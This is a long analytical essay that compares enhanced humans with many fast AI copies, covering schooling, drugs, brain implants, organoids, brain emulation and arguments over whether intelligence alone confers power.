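The figure of 43,800 working years comes from adding up the copies' hours of thought, but some thinking has to be done in sequence. If a project needs 10,000 hours of thinking, of which 1,000 must be done one after another, the woman takes five years. The thousand copies need 100 hours for the sequential part, where only their speed helps, and less than an hour for the rest. They finish in just over four days, about 430 times as fast as she does. If the project also includes a year of waiting for cells to grow, she takes six years and the copies take slightly more than one.

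On some problems, even a huge amount of extra work achieves little. If each component added to a design doubles the number of combinations to check, 43,800 times as much work allows only 15 more components. Genewein and colleagues note that more computing power alone is famously ineffective on such problems, and that people usually solve them by finding a good shortcut. The woman might see a shortcut that the copies miss.

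Human research faces the same difficulties, but societies have made progress by adding researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. Training that many people takes years, whereas the owner of a data centre could start 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by pausing other jobs.

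Copies might also work together better than people. Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one shared goal, which would avoid the quarrels and divided loyalties of human organisations. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could talk to every employee and so would need few layers of management. But they leave open whether near-identical models can match the benefits human groups get from their members' differences.

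### Whether slow communication makes deeper thinkers

Lawrence suggests that one of the machines' advantages may also be a weakness. He divides a mind's computing rate by its communication rate and calls the result its embodiment factor. For a desktop computer in 2017, he estimated 10 billion operations a second and 1 billion bits a second, which gives 10. For a person, he estimated a quintillion operations a second and 100 bits a second, which gives 10<sup>16</sup>. He compares the human mind to a racing car with bicycle tyres, which has enormous power but can put very little of it on the road.

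People therefore have to choose carefully what to communicate, which requires a detailed model of what others already know. Lawrence retells a scene that a screenwriter described to him. A man whose partner's mother has been seriously ill comes home and finds his partner sitting in silence. He goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle she bursts into tears, because she realises he knows what has happened. They understand each other well enough to communicate this through a sound that carries almost no information.

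Genewein and colleagues report that Lawrence has also argued that machines which can exchange data freely may never need such compact models of the world, and so may not learn to form them. If that is right, the company's copies could lack the kind of thinking that produces a new scientific concept. Genewein and colleagues take a related worry seriously. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but only on science from before Newton, would arrive at general relativity.

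They reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, which may or may not be enough. They also think a large group of copies could go well beyond human level even if no single copy did. This second reply works for problems that existing concepts can solve, but it is much weaker for a problem that needs a new concept, since every copy would lack it. The evidence on both sides is thin. Lawrence's ratio shows that people are under pressure to compress what they say, but not that low bandwidth is the only way to get deep ideas. A developer could impose a similar pressure by restricting what copies may send to one another.

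### Enhanced people with computers

The woman could use computers too, and the company's program might then work for her. Genewein and colleagues accept that faster computers help people, but they expect AI systems to benefit far more. Their definition of superintelligence limits the experts to technology available by 2010, because people with unlimited tools could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. They also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once it performs practically as well alone as with a large group of people. Enhancing people would make this definition harder to meet, because more capable people would keep contributing something useful for longer.

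How much the woman could add depends partly on how fast she can read. Suppose each copy writes one page of 300 words for every hour of thinking. Together they would write about 26 billion words a year. If she read 250 words a minute for all 2,000 of her working hours, she would get through 30 million words, or about one page in 900. She would have to rely on other copies to choose and summarise the rest. She could still decide which problems to work on and which results to trust, and one good decision might save the copies thousands of hours. But she would base it on a tiny part of what they had found, and a higher IQ would do little to speed up her reading.

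## The case for adding technology to the human brain

The enhanced woman could read only about one page in 900 of what a thousand machine copies write, so some people want to connect human brains directly to the machines. Ray Kurzweil, an AI scientist who has predicted for decades that people will merge with machines, thinks even a smartphone gets in the way. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," he says in International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. He now advises that start-up, Subsense, which hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with a headset. So far it has shown only a mock-up of the headset.

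Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, in 2016. According to *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), he argues that AI will keep improving until it makes people obsolete, unless they augment themselves radically by merging with it. The paper adds that he has been much less clear about how this would work. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that he hopes people with implants will eventually send information faster than anyone can by speaking or typing.

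Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, supports merging people with machines for a different reason. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He wanted people and machines to form one team whose members care about each other. He thought the merge had already begun through phones and social media, and that it might end with electrodes in the brain or just with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. In a later post, which TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly".

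Musk's argument is about keeping up with machines and Altman's is about avoiding a fight with them, and an implant that solved one problem might not solve the other. For example, Altman wrote that he had become addicted to the internet because he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. This connected him closely to a machine, but it mostly served the companies that ran the algorithms. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes Altman's essay and objects that a merge would itself be the end of humanity. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* sides with Altman, arguing that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without some fusion with machines.

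In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, a company Altman had co-founded to build new kinds of brain interface. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. OpenAI has a commercial reason to hold this view, because it also sells the AI that such a device would connect to.

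### Schooling, drugs and stimulation

The most ordinary way to raise intelligence is more schooling. A 2018 meta-analysis by the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined the best studies of this effect, covering 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the meta-analysis's three main results. Children who started school a year earlier gained 5.23 IQ points, an extra year of basic education added 2.06 points, and an extra year of higher education added 1.20.

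The first two estimates come from natural experiments. Norway, for instance, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, but some areas did so earlier than others. Researchers could therefore compare the military service test scores of over 100,000 young men who differed mainly in where they lived. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year of schooling raised scores by about 3.7 points.

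The estimate for higher education is less reliable. It compares students with other people who had the same score before university, but a single test score is a noisy measure of ability. If the students were already slightly more able than their scores showed, university did not cause all of their apparent gain. *A formal model* finds a smaller effect after accounting for this noise.

Schooling may also raise scores without making people better at unfamiliar problems. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes schooling's main purpose as teaching specific knowledge and skills, although the practice could also improve reasoning and memory. Either way, schooling won't produce anyone 7 SD above average, because at 2.06 points a year, someone of average ability would need 51 more years of basic education to gain the required 105 points, even if the gains never shrank.

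Stimulants do less. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined trials of modafinil, a drug for people who fall asleep during the day. A dose improved test performance by about 0.12 SD, which would be less than 2 points on an IQ scale, and the effect wears off. In *Not so smart?* (Bowman et al., 2023), healthy volunteers took modafinil or one of two other stimulants, then chose which items to pack in a bag to get the most value within a weight limit. They tried harder on the drugs but made worse choices.

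The evidence for electrical stimulation through the scalp is mixed. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions of weak direct current and found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking. Grover and colleagues (2022) found that four days of treatment with alternating current improved older adults' memory for word lists for at least a month afterward. Erler and Müller describe direct-current stimulation as apparently safe, though nobody knows much about long-term use. They are more doubtful about headbands that measure brain waves to help schoolchildren pay attention, since children may concentrate better simply because they know someone is watching them.

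In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs and brain stimulation as "weaksauce". He gives no data, and his only argument is against stimulation. People already have occasional moments when nothing inhibits them and they think as well as they ever will. A treatment that removed inhibitions could make those moments more common, but probably wouldn't improve their best thinking.

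### Working with AI

A calculator helps people multiply correctly without making them better at mathematics. Erler and Müller therefore separate tools from enhancements, which have to change how the person functions. They use "intellectual augmentation" for both. If the question is whether people can keep pace with machines, this distinction matters less than whether a person with an AI does better than the AI alone.

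In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with AI to people and AI working alone. People with AI did clearly better than people without it, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Teams lost most on decisions and seemed to do better at creating things such as text, though few of the experiments tested that.

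Most of those systems were much weaker than today's, so the averages are out of date, but studies of later models have found similar results. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those who could not scored 74%, and GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. In a 2025 follow-up, 92 doctors had to decide on treatment. This time GPT-4 did help, raising the doctors' scores by about 6.5 percentage points, roughly to the level of GPT-4 alone.

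Members of the public got even less out of such models. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. Some left out details the model needed, and some did not act on a correct suggestion.

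Even a skilled person can make results worse by correcting a good AI. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A doctor checks the answers and overrules 20 of them. Even if she catches all ten mistakes, she also changes ten correct answers to wrong ones, and the total stays at 90. She improves on the AI only if more than half of the answers she overrules are wrong, which gets harder as the AI gets better. If the AI made only one mistake in 100, she would have to overrule that answer and no others.

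When an AI is better at a task, a person can still contribute in three ways. She can give it information it has no other way of getting, such as how a patient looked when he walked in. She can decide what goal it should serve, since the right treatment depends on what the patient wants. She may also spot a mistake that the AI makes every time, which running more copies of it would never reveal, and an enhanced person would probably be better at this. None of these contributions requires her to think as fast as the AI, but a better connection to it makes only the first easier.

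Some philosophers also want AI to help people choose their aims. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for an AI moral adviser that would monitor its user's body and mind, point out her biases and work out what her stated values imply. One version would only ask questions, as Socrates did, so that the user would have to do the thinking herself. But a company could design an adviser to nudge her towards its products.

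### What implants can read

Only about a hundred people worldwide have had a brain-computer interface surgically implanted in a trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Reuters reported in January 2026 that 21 people had enrolled in Neuralink's trials. In July 2024 Musk had predicted a thousand by 2026.

The first was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a magazine profile with the same title as Altman's essay. A surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons, and software turns these into cursor movements. Arbaugh can browse the web, send messages and play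 chess.

Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, according to *2026 Annual Report*, a newsletter by the commentator McGill and so not the strongest source. Many of them may not work. Some of Arbaugh's threads slipped out of his brain within weeks, leaving 10 to 15% of his electrodes working. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* describes the next patient. Neuralink says it has since improved the operation and got better signals from 18 of the following 20 people.

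The best-documented results come from another team, which used only 256 electrodes. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports on Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old whose ALS has made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons put the electrodes in a brain region that coordinates speech, and when he tries to speak, the system turns his brain signals into words. Over nearly two years, he has used it at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced close to 2 million words, averaging 56 a minute. In controlled tests, it got over 99% of words right. It helps him keep his job and explain things to his daughter, who barely remembers him talking.

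Other patients type by trying to move their fingers. One reached 22 words a minute this way, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and Neuralink says some of its participants have reached 40. In November 2026, Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* reported that a participant could use his implant to direct Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on his computer, and that he had phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. Neuralink has tried these prototype features with only one person and has not published their speed or accuracy.

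This comes closest to what people mean by a merge, but the implant adds nothing to the participant's thinking. He decides what he wants, and the electrodes record his attempt to say it. Harrell composes his own sentences, and Arbaugh chooses his own chess moves. For someone who can't speak or move, being able to communicate those decisions is an enormous gain. A healthy person could give Grok the same order by talking to it, at about 150 words a minute.

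### Ten bits a second

Musk's hope that implants will outpace speech assumes that people have more to say than their mouths and fingers can deliver. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed the speed of many human activities and found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at around 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. When someone types, their choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between letters doesn't.

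A typist who manages 120 words a minute types about 10 letters a second. Readers can often guess the next letter of English, so each letter carries only about 1 bit of information, which makes 10 bits a second. By the same calculation, Harrell's 56 words a minute is about 5 bits a second, and ordinary talk is about 12. In Neuralink's own tests, which Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) summarises, a healthy person using a mouse manages 8 to 10 bits a second, and the company's fastest participant has gone slightly above 10. Lawrence's estimate of 2,000 bits a minute, or about 33 a second, is about three times higher.

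The devices are likely to get much faster. After the second operation, Musk predicted that in coming years Neuralink would start "vastly exceeding the world record by orders of magnitude". Paradromics, a competitor, claims in *Think Fast* that its device can already carry more than 200 bits a second. But if people produce only about 10 bits a second, they would use about a twentieth of that capacity. Zheng and Meister joke that someone typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might eventually match a phone call.

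A supporter of implants can reply that 10 bits a second is only what reaches the outside world. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits a second, so there is plenty of activity in the brain that an implant might capture before it is reduced to words. But tasks that use very different senses and muscles run at about the same rate, which suggests that the limit is in the brain itself, where a faster connection to the outside would not remove it. The survey counts only what changes the result of a task, so it cannot rule out that some of the brain's other activity would be useful to a computer. So far, nobody has transferred a half-formed idea from a person's brain to a machine that could finish it.

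Sending information into the brain could matter more. If the woman could take in 26 billion words a year, she would know everything her copies had found. But the electrodes would have to deliver those words in a form her neurons could process, and she would still have to think about them.

### What it would take to add thought

Benson-Tilsen thinks a more promising use of electrodes is to connect parts of the brain to each other. About half of the human brain is white matter, the insulated fibres that carry signals between distant regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents. Those fibres use a lot of space and energy, so evolution probably wouldn't have kept so many unless communication between regions was important for thinking. He guesses that metal wires or optical cables could do the same job faster and in less space. The neurons at each end might learn to use the new connections,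 as they do with natural ones, and no programmer would have to understand the signals.

The obstacle is the number of connections. He estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million, and that present implants provide fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, about a thousandth of a million. McGill reports that the company's roadmap calls for more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. Even if Neuralink keeps to that schedule, the 2028 device would have a fortieth of a million.

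More electrodes would also do more damage. Benson-Tilsen says that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, which patients can tolerate with a thousand electrodes but perhaps not with millions. Electrodes also wouldn't carry the chemical signals that real synapses carry in both directions, which may be important for learning. He would like someone to try connecting two people's brains. That might take a hundredth as many connections as his other plan, so devices not much better than today's might be enough, but he isn't sure that the pair would solve problems much better than two people talking.

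Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound instead of electrodes, as its founders explained in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and detect only nearby neurons, whereas ultrasound can go many centimetres deep and still show details a tenth of a millimetre across. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from another ultrasound company, claims that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. That is enough to move a cursor, but thoughts are spread over much more of the brain.

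Ultrasound on its own mostly shows blood flow, which rises when neurons are active but takes seconds to change, while neurons fire in milliseconds. Merge Labs therefore hopes to put proteins into neurons that would make their activity visible to ultrasound. This would probably require a gene therapy that reaches most of the brain, and none exists. Alex Blania, one of the founders, says "there's still a lot of scientific risk" and expects the work to take many years. The company has raised $252 million for it. Even if ultrasound could read the whole brain, adding to someone's thinking would also require changing what the neurons do. Ultrasound can influence brain activity, but nobody has used it to put anything as specific as a sentence into someone's mind.

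Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues that implants would eventually fail to keep people in charge even if all the engineering worked. In his model, the machine attached to a person can grow without limit, but the person has to follow what it is doing to really agree to its decisions. Her brain can handle only a limited flow of information, so the number of decisions that are truly her own reaches a ceiling. Any further growth in the machine adds decisions that she only appears to make. Kitamura did no experiments, and his result follows from his assumptions. But the difficulty he describes is much the same as that of the doctor who has to check the answers of an AI that is better than she is.

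### Growing more brain

Kitamura proposes getting past the ceiling by adding to people's brains. Biologists can grow human stem cells into organoids, small lumps of tissue with working neurons, and in principle surgeons could connect these to a patient's brain. Any decisions made in the new tissue would arguably still be the patient's own. Kitamura assumes that adding more tissue would pose a greater risk to the patient's sense of identity, so he prefers a mixture of organoids and electronics.

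Benson-Tilsen considers two versions. One keeps the tissue in a vat and connects it to the brain with electrodes, so the skull doesn't limit its size. He mentions DishBrain, a layer of neurons in a dish that researchers taught to play a crude version of Pong in 2022. The other transplants more than 100 million neurons into the head, about a thousandth of what a brain already has. Human organoids have grown connections with the brains of mice, and surgeons have tried smaller transplants for brain damage. But no one knows how to grow neurons of good enough quality, or whether their arrangement matters. If thinking depends more on the links between distant regions than on the number of neurons, extra tissue would do little. No experiment has yet made a healthy person better at anything by this method.

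### Running a brain on a computer

Whole brain emulation would replace the biological brain with a computer model of it, in three steps. Researchers would first have to scan a brain in enough detail to see every neuron and its connections, which today means slicing up a dead brain and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. They would then model what each neuron does when signals arrive and how its connections change during learning. Finally, they would run the whole model on a computer, with a real or simulated body so that it can sense and act.

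Scanning has advanced the most. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. That cube contained about half a billion connections, and the data took up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain has about 1.3 million times the cube's volume.

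A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does. Simulating the fly has gone better in some ways. Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in the FlyWire map the same very simple behaviour, and their model correctly predicted which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. That is impressive for such a crude model, but feeding is a reflex, and the model does not learn. Neuroscientists also know little about the slow processes inside neurons, lasting more than about five seconds, that make Benson-Tilsen doubtful of emulation.

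Computing power may be the smallest problem, since the fastest supercomputers can already do about as many calculations a second as a brain, if the earlier estimates are right. But the requirement could be much higher if the chemistry inside each neuron matters.

A successful emulation would give a person nearly all the advantages that make machines hard to keep up with. The woman's emulation could run at ten times her speed, and a company could start 5,000 copies of it in an afternoon. Emulation is the only method here that would remove the limits of a single brain in a skull.

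Benson-Tilsen ranks emulation low partly because a flawed emulation would have the same advantages. He thinks flaws are likely to affect its values in particular. The deep brain structures that have most to do with what people want are more varied than the cortex, so scientists would need longer to model them accurately. Engineers in a hurry might get the cortex right first and adjust the deeper parts until the emulation seemed to work. The result could reason like the woman and remember her life, but want different things.

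## The case that intelligence alone does not decide who holds power

Some anthropologists, computer scientists, physicists and philosophers doubt an assumption common among advocates of both enhanced people and machines, that whoever thinks better, or does more thinking, will have the advantage. They argue either that accumulated know-how, a mind's surroundings or the slow pace of experiments and institutions matters more, or that minds cannot differ as much as people imagine. An argument for expecting less of a superhuman machine should also apply to a superhuman person, unless it depends on something that machines have more of.

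### Stranded explorers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate the planet because they learn from one another. No individual could work out in one lifetime everything needed to live in even a simple foraging society. Henrich concludes that people thrive in almost every habitat on land because of know-how built up over many generations, and that individual cleverness cannot explain their success.

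*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) supports the first premise with the fate of stranded explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the North West Passage with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped him at King William Island in the Arctic, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The island was rich in food, and the Netsilik name for its main harbour means "lots of fat", but all of Franklin's men died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

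A hunter had a lot to learn. To catch a seal in winter, he had to find its breathing hole under the snow and feel the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole again and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down over the opening moved.

Franklin's expedition is a messy test of what intelligence can do, because lead from the food tins may have poisoned the men and because there were more than a hundred of them in a region where the Inuit lived in small groups. The Polar Inuit of Greenland are a better example. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools and badly needed them, but did without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced them. This is good evidence that people of ordinary ability cannot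 easily reinvent a lost technology, though it doesn't show what someone at 7 SD could reinvent.

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, apply the same idea to modern inventors. They compare people in a society to neurons in a brain, and argue that new ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had read the same books and visited similar islands before each thought of natural selection. IQ correlates with measures of creativity at about 0.20, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". He and Henrich admit that they rely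 on selected examples. They also acknowledge, as an obvious difficulty for their argument, that millions of people lived in the same society as Darwin and Wallace but only those two developed the theory.

Muthukrishna and Henrich also think IQ largely measures how much of a culture's know-how a person has picked up. Among the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, age explained about half of the variation in children's scores in villages with schools and less than 1% in villages without them. If they are right, an enhanced child would need good schooling to show much of her advantage on a test.

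A mathematical model by Henrich can show how far intelligence could compensate for population size. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. The average learner falls short of that person's skill by α, and β measures how widely learners vary. On average, the best of *N* learners reaches that person's skill minus α plus β ln *N*, so the skill improves only if β ln *N* is greater than α. Suppose a group of 1,000 is just large enough to keep a craft going, which makes α equal to 6.9β. If more intelligent learners fell short by only 5.9β, about 370 of them would be enough. In this model, intelligence can make up for a smaller population as long as it helps people copy more accurately.

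The strongest reply to the culture argument is that only certain brains can accumulate culture. Culture may explain why Amundsen did better than Franklin, but it doesn't explain why humans make parkas and chimpanzees don't. When researchers left honey in logs for wild chimpanzees, with a stick already in the hole, chimpanzees whose communities did not use sticks in this way ignored the stick or threw it away. Muthukrishna and Henrich themselves include "smart ancestors" among the conditions that help culture to take off.

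Machines don't have to invent culture either. A developer can train a program on much of what people have written and then copy the result exactly. In Henrich's model, exact copying makes α zero, so no skill would be lost, however few copies there were. It also makes β zero, so no copy would improve on the original by a lucky mistake, and the developer would need another source of variety. A program that learns from text may also lack skills that people pass on by showing each other, just as Franklin did not learn from his library how to survive in the Arctic. But Carlsmith points out that non-human agents could form groups and develop technology too, so the importance of groups does not guarantee that humans will stay in charge.

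On King William Island, the enhanced woman would need the Netsilik as much as Franklin's men did. Her intelligence might even get her into trouble. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste do harm over many years. If a clever newcomer skipped a step that seemed pointless, she would save time but slowly poison her family.

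The culture argument therefore weakens the case for a lone genius much more than the case for the company, which has many copies and can pass on knowledge without errors. It also supports enhancing many people slightly over enhancing a few people greatly, which some of Benson-Tilsen's critics prefer too.

### Chollet and the limits of circumstance

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, thinks circumstances limit what any mind can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argues that every intelligent system is specialised for the problems it faces, so an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. A brain also needs the right body and upbringing to develop its abilities, and most human problem-solving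 relies on external tools such as books, mathematics and computers. He concludes that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today, and that only a whole civilisation could build something better than itself. As evidence, he notes that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world.

Chollet supports the first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that in the real world, all possible problems are not equally likely. The world is full of patterns, and some learners can pick up more of them than others. Laplace's rule, for example, predicts coin tosses by putting the chance of another head at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about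 two thirds. The rule cannot beat guessing on a fair coin, but it soon learns the bias of any other. It cannot detect that a coin is strictly alternating between heads and tails, which a person would see almost at once. Humans are more general learners than Laplace's rule, and the Moon landings show that they are also more general learners than octopuses.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that Chollet's argument would apply equally to chimpanzees. Their abilities also depend on their bodies, upbringing and surroundings, and even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. Humans do, so those facts about chimpanzees didn't show what a different kind of mind could achieve. Chollet could answer that humans built rockets only as a civilisation, over thousands of years, but chimpanzees have had at least as long, and he still needs the human brain to explain the difference.

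Yudkowsky argues that high-IQ people tell us little about machines because all humans have nearly the same design. If a new ability needed ten genetic parts and half the population had each of them, only about 1 person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts. Nearly everyone must therefore share the same complex abilities, and von Neumann's brain was a slightly better version of the usual one. This argument also applies to the woman, because her genome would consist of variants that people already carry. Hsu's thousands of small improvements could still add up in her, but Yudkowsky's reply gives no reason to expect from her what he expects from a machine.

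Yudkowsky's main example of a machine that outdid a civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. The example is less impressive than it looks, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games against itself, whereas nobody can write down the rules of a disease. He accepts that every learner needs some experience, but says Chollet has not shown that it needs a lot. That is fair, but Yudkowsky hasn't shown that a little would be enough for biology.

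Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four chess masters. He takes it as evidence that human groups are bad at combining their thinking, presumably because speech is so slow. It may also be the best evidence in the exchange for the woman's side, since one slightly better brain beat thousands of others. But it was only one game, and choosing a chess move is a task that suits a single mind.

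Chollet's description of AI as extremely specialised was accurate in 2017 but no longer is. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems, from mathematical proofs to translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Chollet's point that a mind needs the right experience still applies. An enhanced person born 10,000 years ago would have had no science to learn, and one born today can learn only what today's laboratories and libraries offer. The company's program has the same limit, but the company can place copies in a hospital, a laboratory and a simulated economy, while the woman gets one upbringing and one career.

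### Deutsch and the limits of explanation

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind could be superhuman except in speed and memory. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks the ability to explain things is universal in a similar way. A mind either can create new explanations or it can't, and one that can has no limit on what it could eventually explain. Since people can create new explanations, he concludes that they could understand anything a machine could, and that they can use technology to make up for differences in speed and memory.

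If Deutsch is right, Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees fails. Chimpanzees are below the threshold and people are above it, so the step from one to the other can happen only once. Deutsch compares the idea of facts beyond all human explanation to belief in the supernatural.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples fits this view. He imagines showing someone from 1517 the design for an air conditioner. They could not tell that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. He thinks a superintelligent machine's plans might look equally strange to us. But the person from 1517 lacks only a piece of physics, which a patient teacher could supply. Yudkowsky also ranks learners by how general they are, and the only one he puts above humans is a Solomonoff inductor, an ideal learner that considers every program that could have produced what it sees. No ordinary computer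 could run one, so the ranking leaves open whether anyone could build a mind more general than ours.

The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is the one from computing to understanding. In principle, a person with a pencil could do every calculation in a language model with a trillion adjustable numbers. Producing one word would take about two trillion multiplications and additions, or more than 60,000 years at one per second without sleep, and the person would still have no idea why the model produced that word. A person can carry out the steps of another mind's thinking without understanding its thoughts, so people could be universal in the way computers are and still be unable to grasp some explanations. A mathematician can likewise check every line of a long proof and not see why it works, so the problem remains even if, as Deutsch can reply, notes and computers extend a person's memory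 enough that no explanation has too many parts.

Even if Deutsch is right in principle, speed and memory matter enormously in practice. Yudkowsky writes of machines that think a million times faster than people. Such a machine could do the thinking of a 50-year career in 26 minutes. The company in the example has only ten times human speed, so the same thinking would take it five years. Even if an unaided human could find the cure for a fatal disease in a few centuries, that would be too late for a patient who has the disease now.

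Of the four arguments, Deutsch's most weakens the case for human enhancement. The woman's best chance against the company was an idea that no good biologist would have in a lifetime. If Deutsch is right that anyone who can explain things can eventually explain anything, a good biologist would just need more time to reach that idea, and the company does 50,000 years of work every year. The woman's advantage would be only faster thinking and a better memory, and computers surpass her in both.

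But the company's program would have to be above the threshold. Deutsch thought nobody knew how to write a program that creates explanations, and if the company's program can't create them, running more copies won't help. The argument also gives people some hope of staying in control, because they could in principle understand anything a machine had discovered. The machine would still have to explain it, and people would need enough time to follow the explanation.

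### Bottlenecks

Even if the company discovers its cure in a week, patients still have to take part in trials, regulators have to read the results, and doctors have to decide to prescribe the drug. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which draws on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell gives an example from law: a new language model is an invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

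In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an invention has large effects only after companies turn it into products and people change how they work. Electric motors took about 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Institutions set the pace of such changes, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable AI to transform society over decades.

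Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as prehistoric people but are powerful enough to change the climate. The difference comes from knowledge and tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool that can make people more powerful as long as they keep control of it. By the same reasoning, raising the woman's IQ would add little to her power unless someone gave her a laboratory, a budget or a job with authority.

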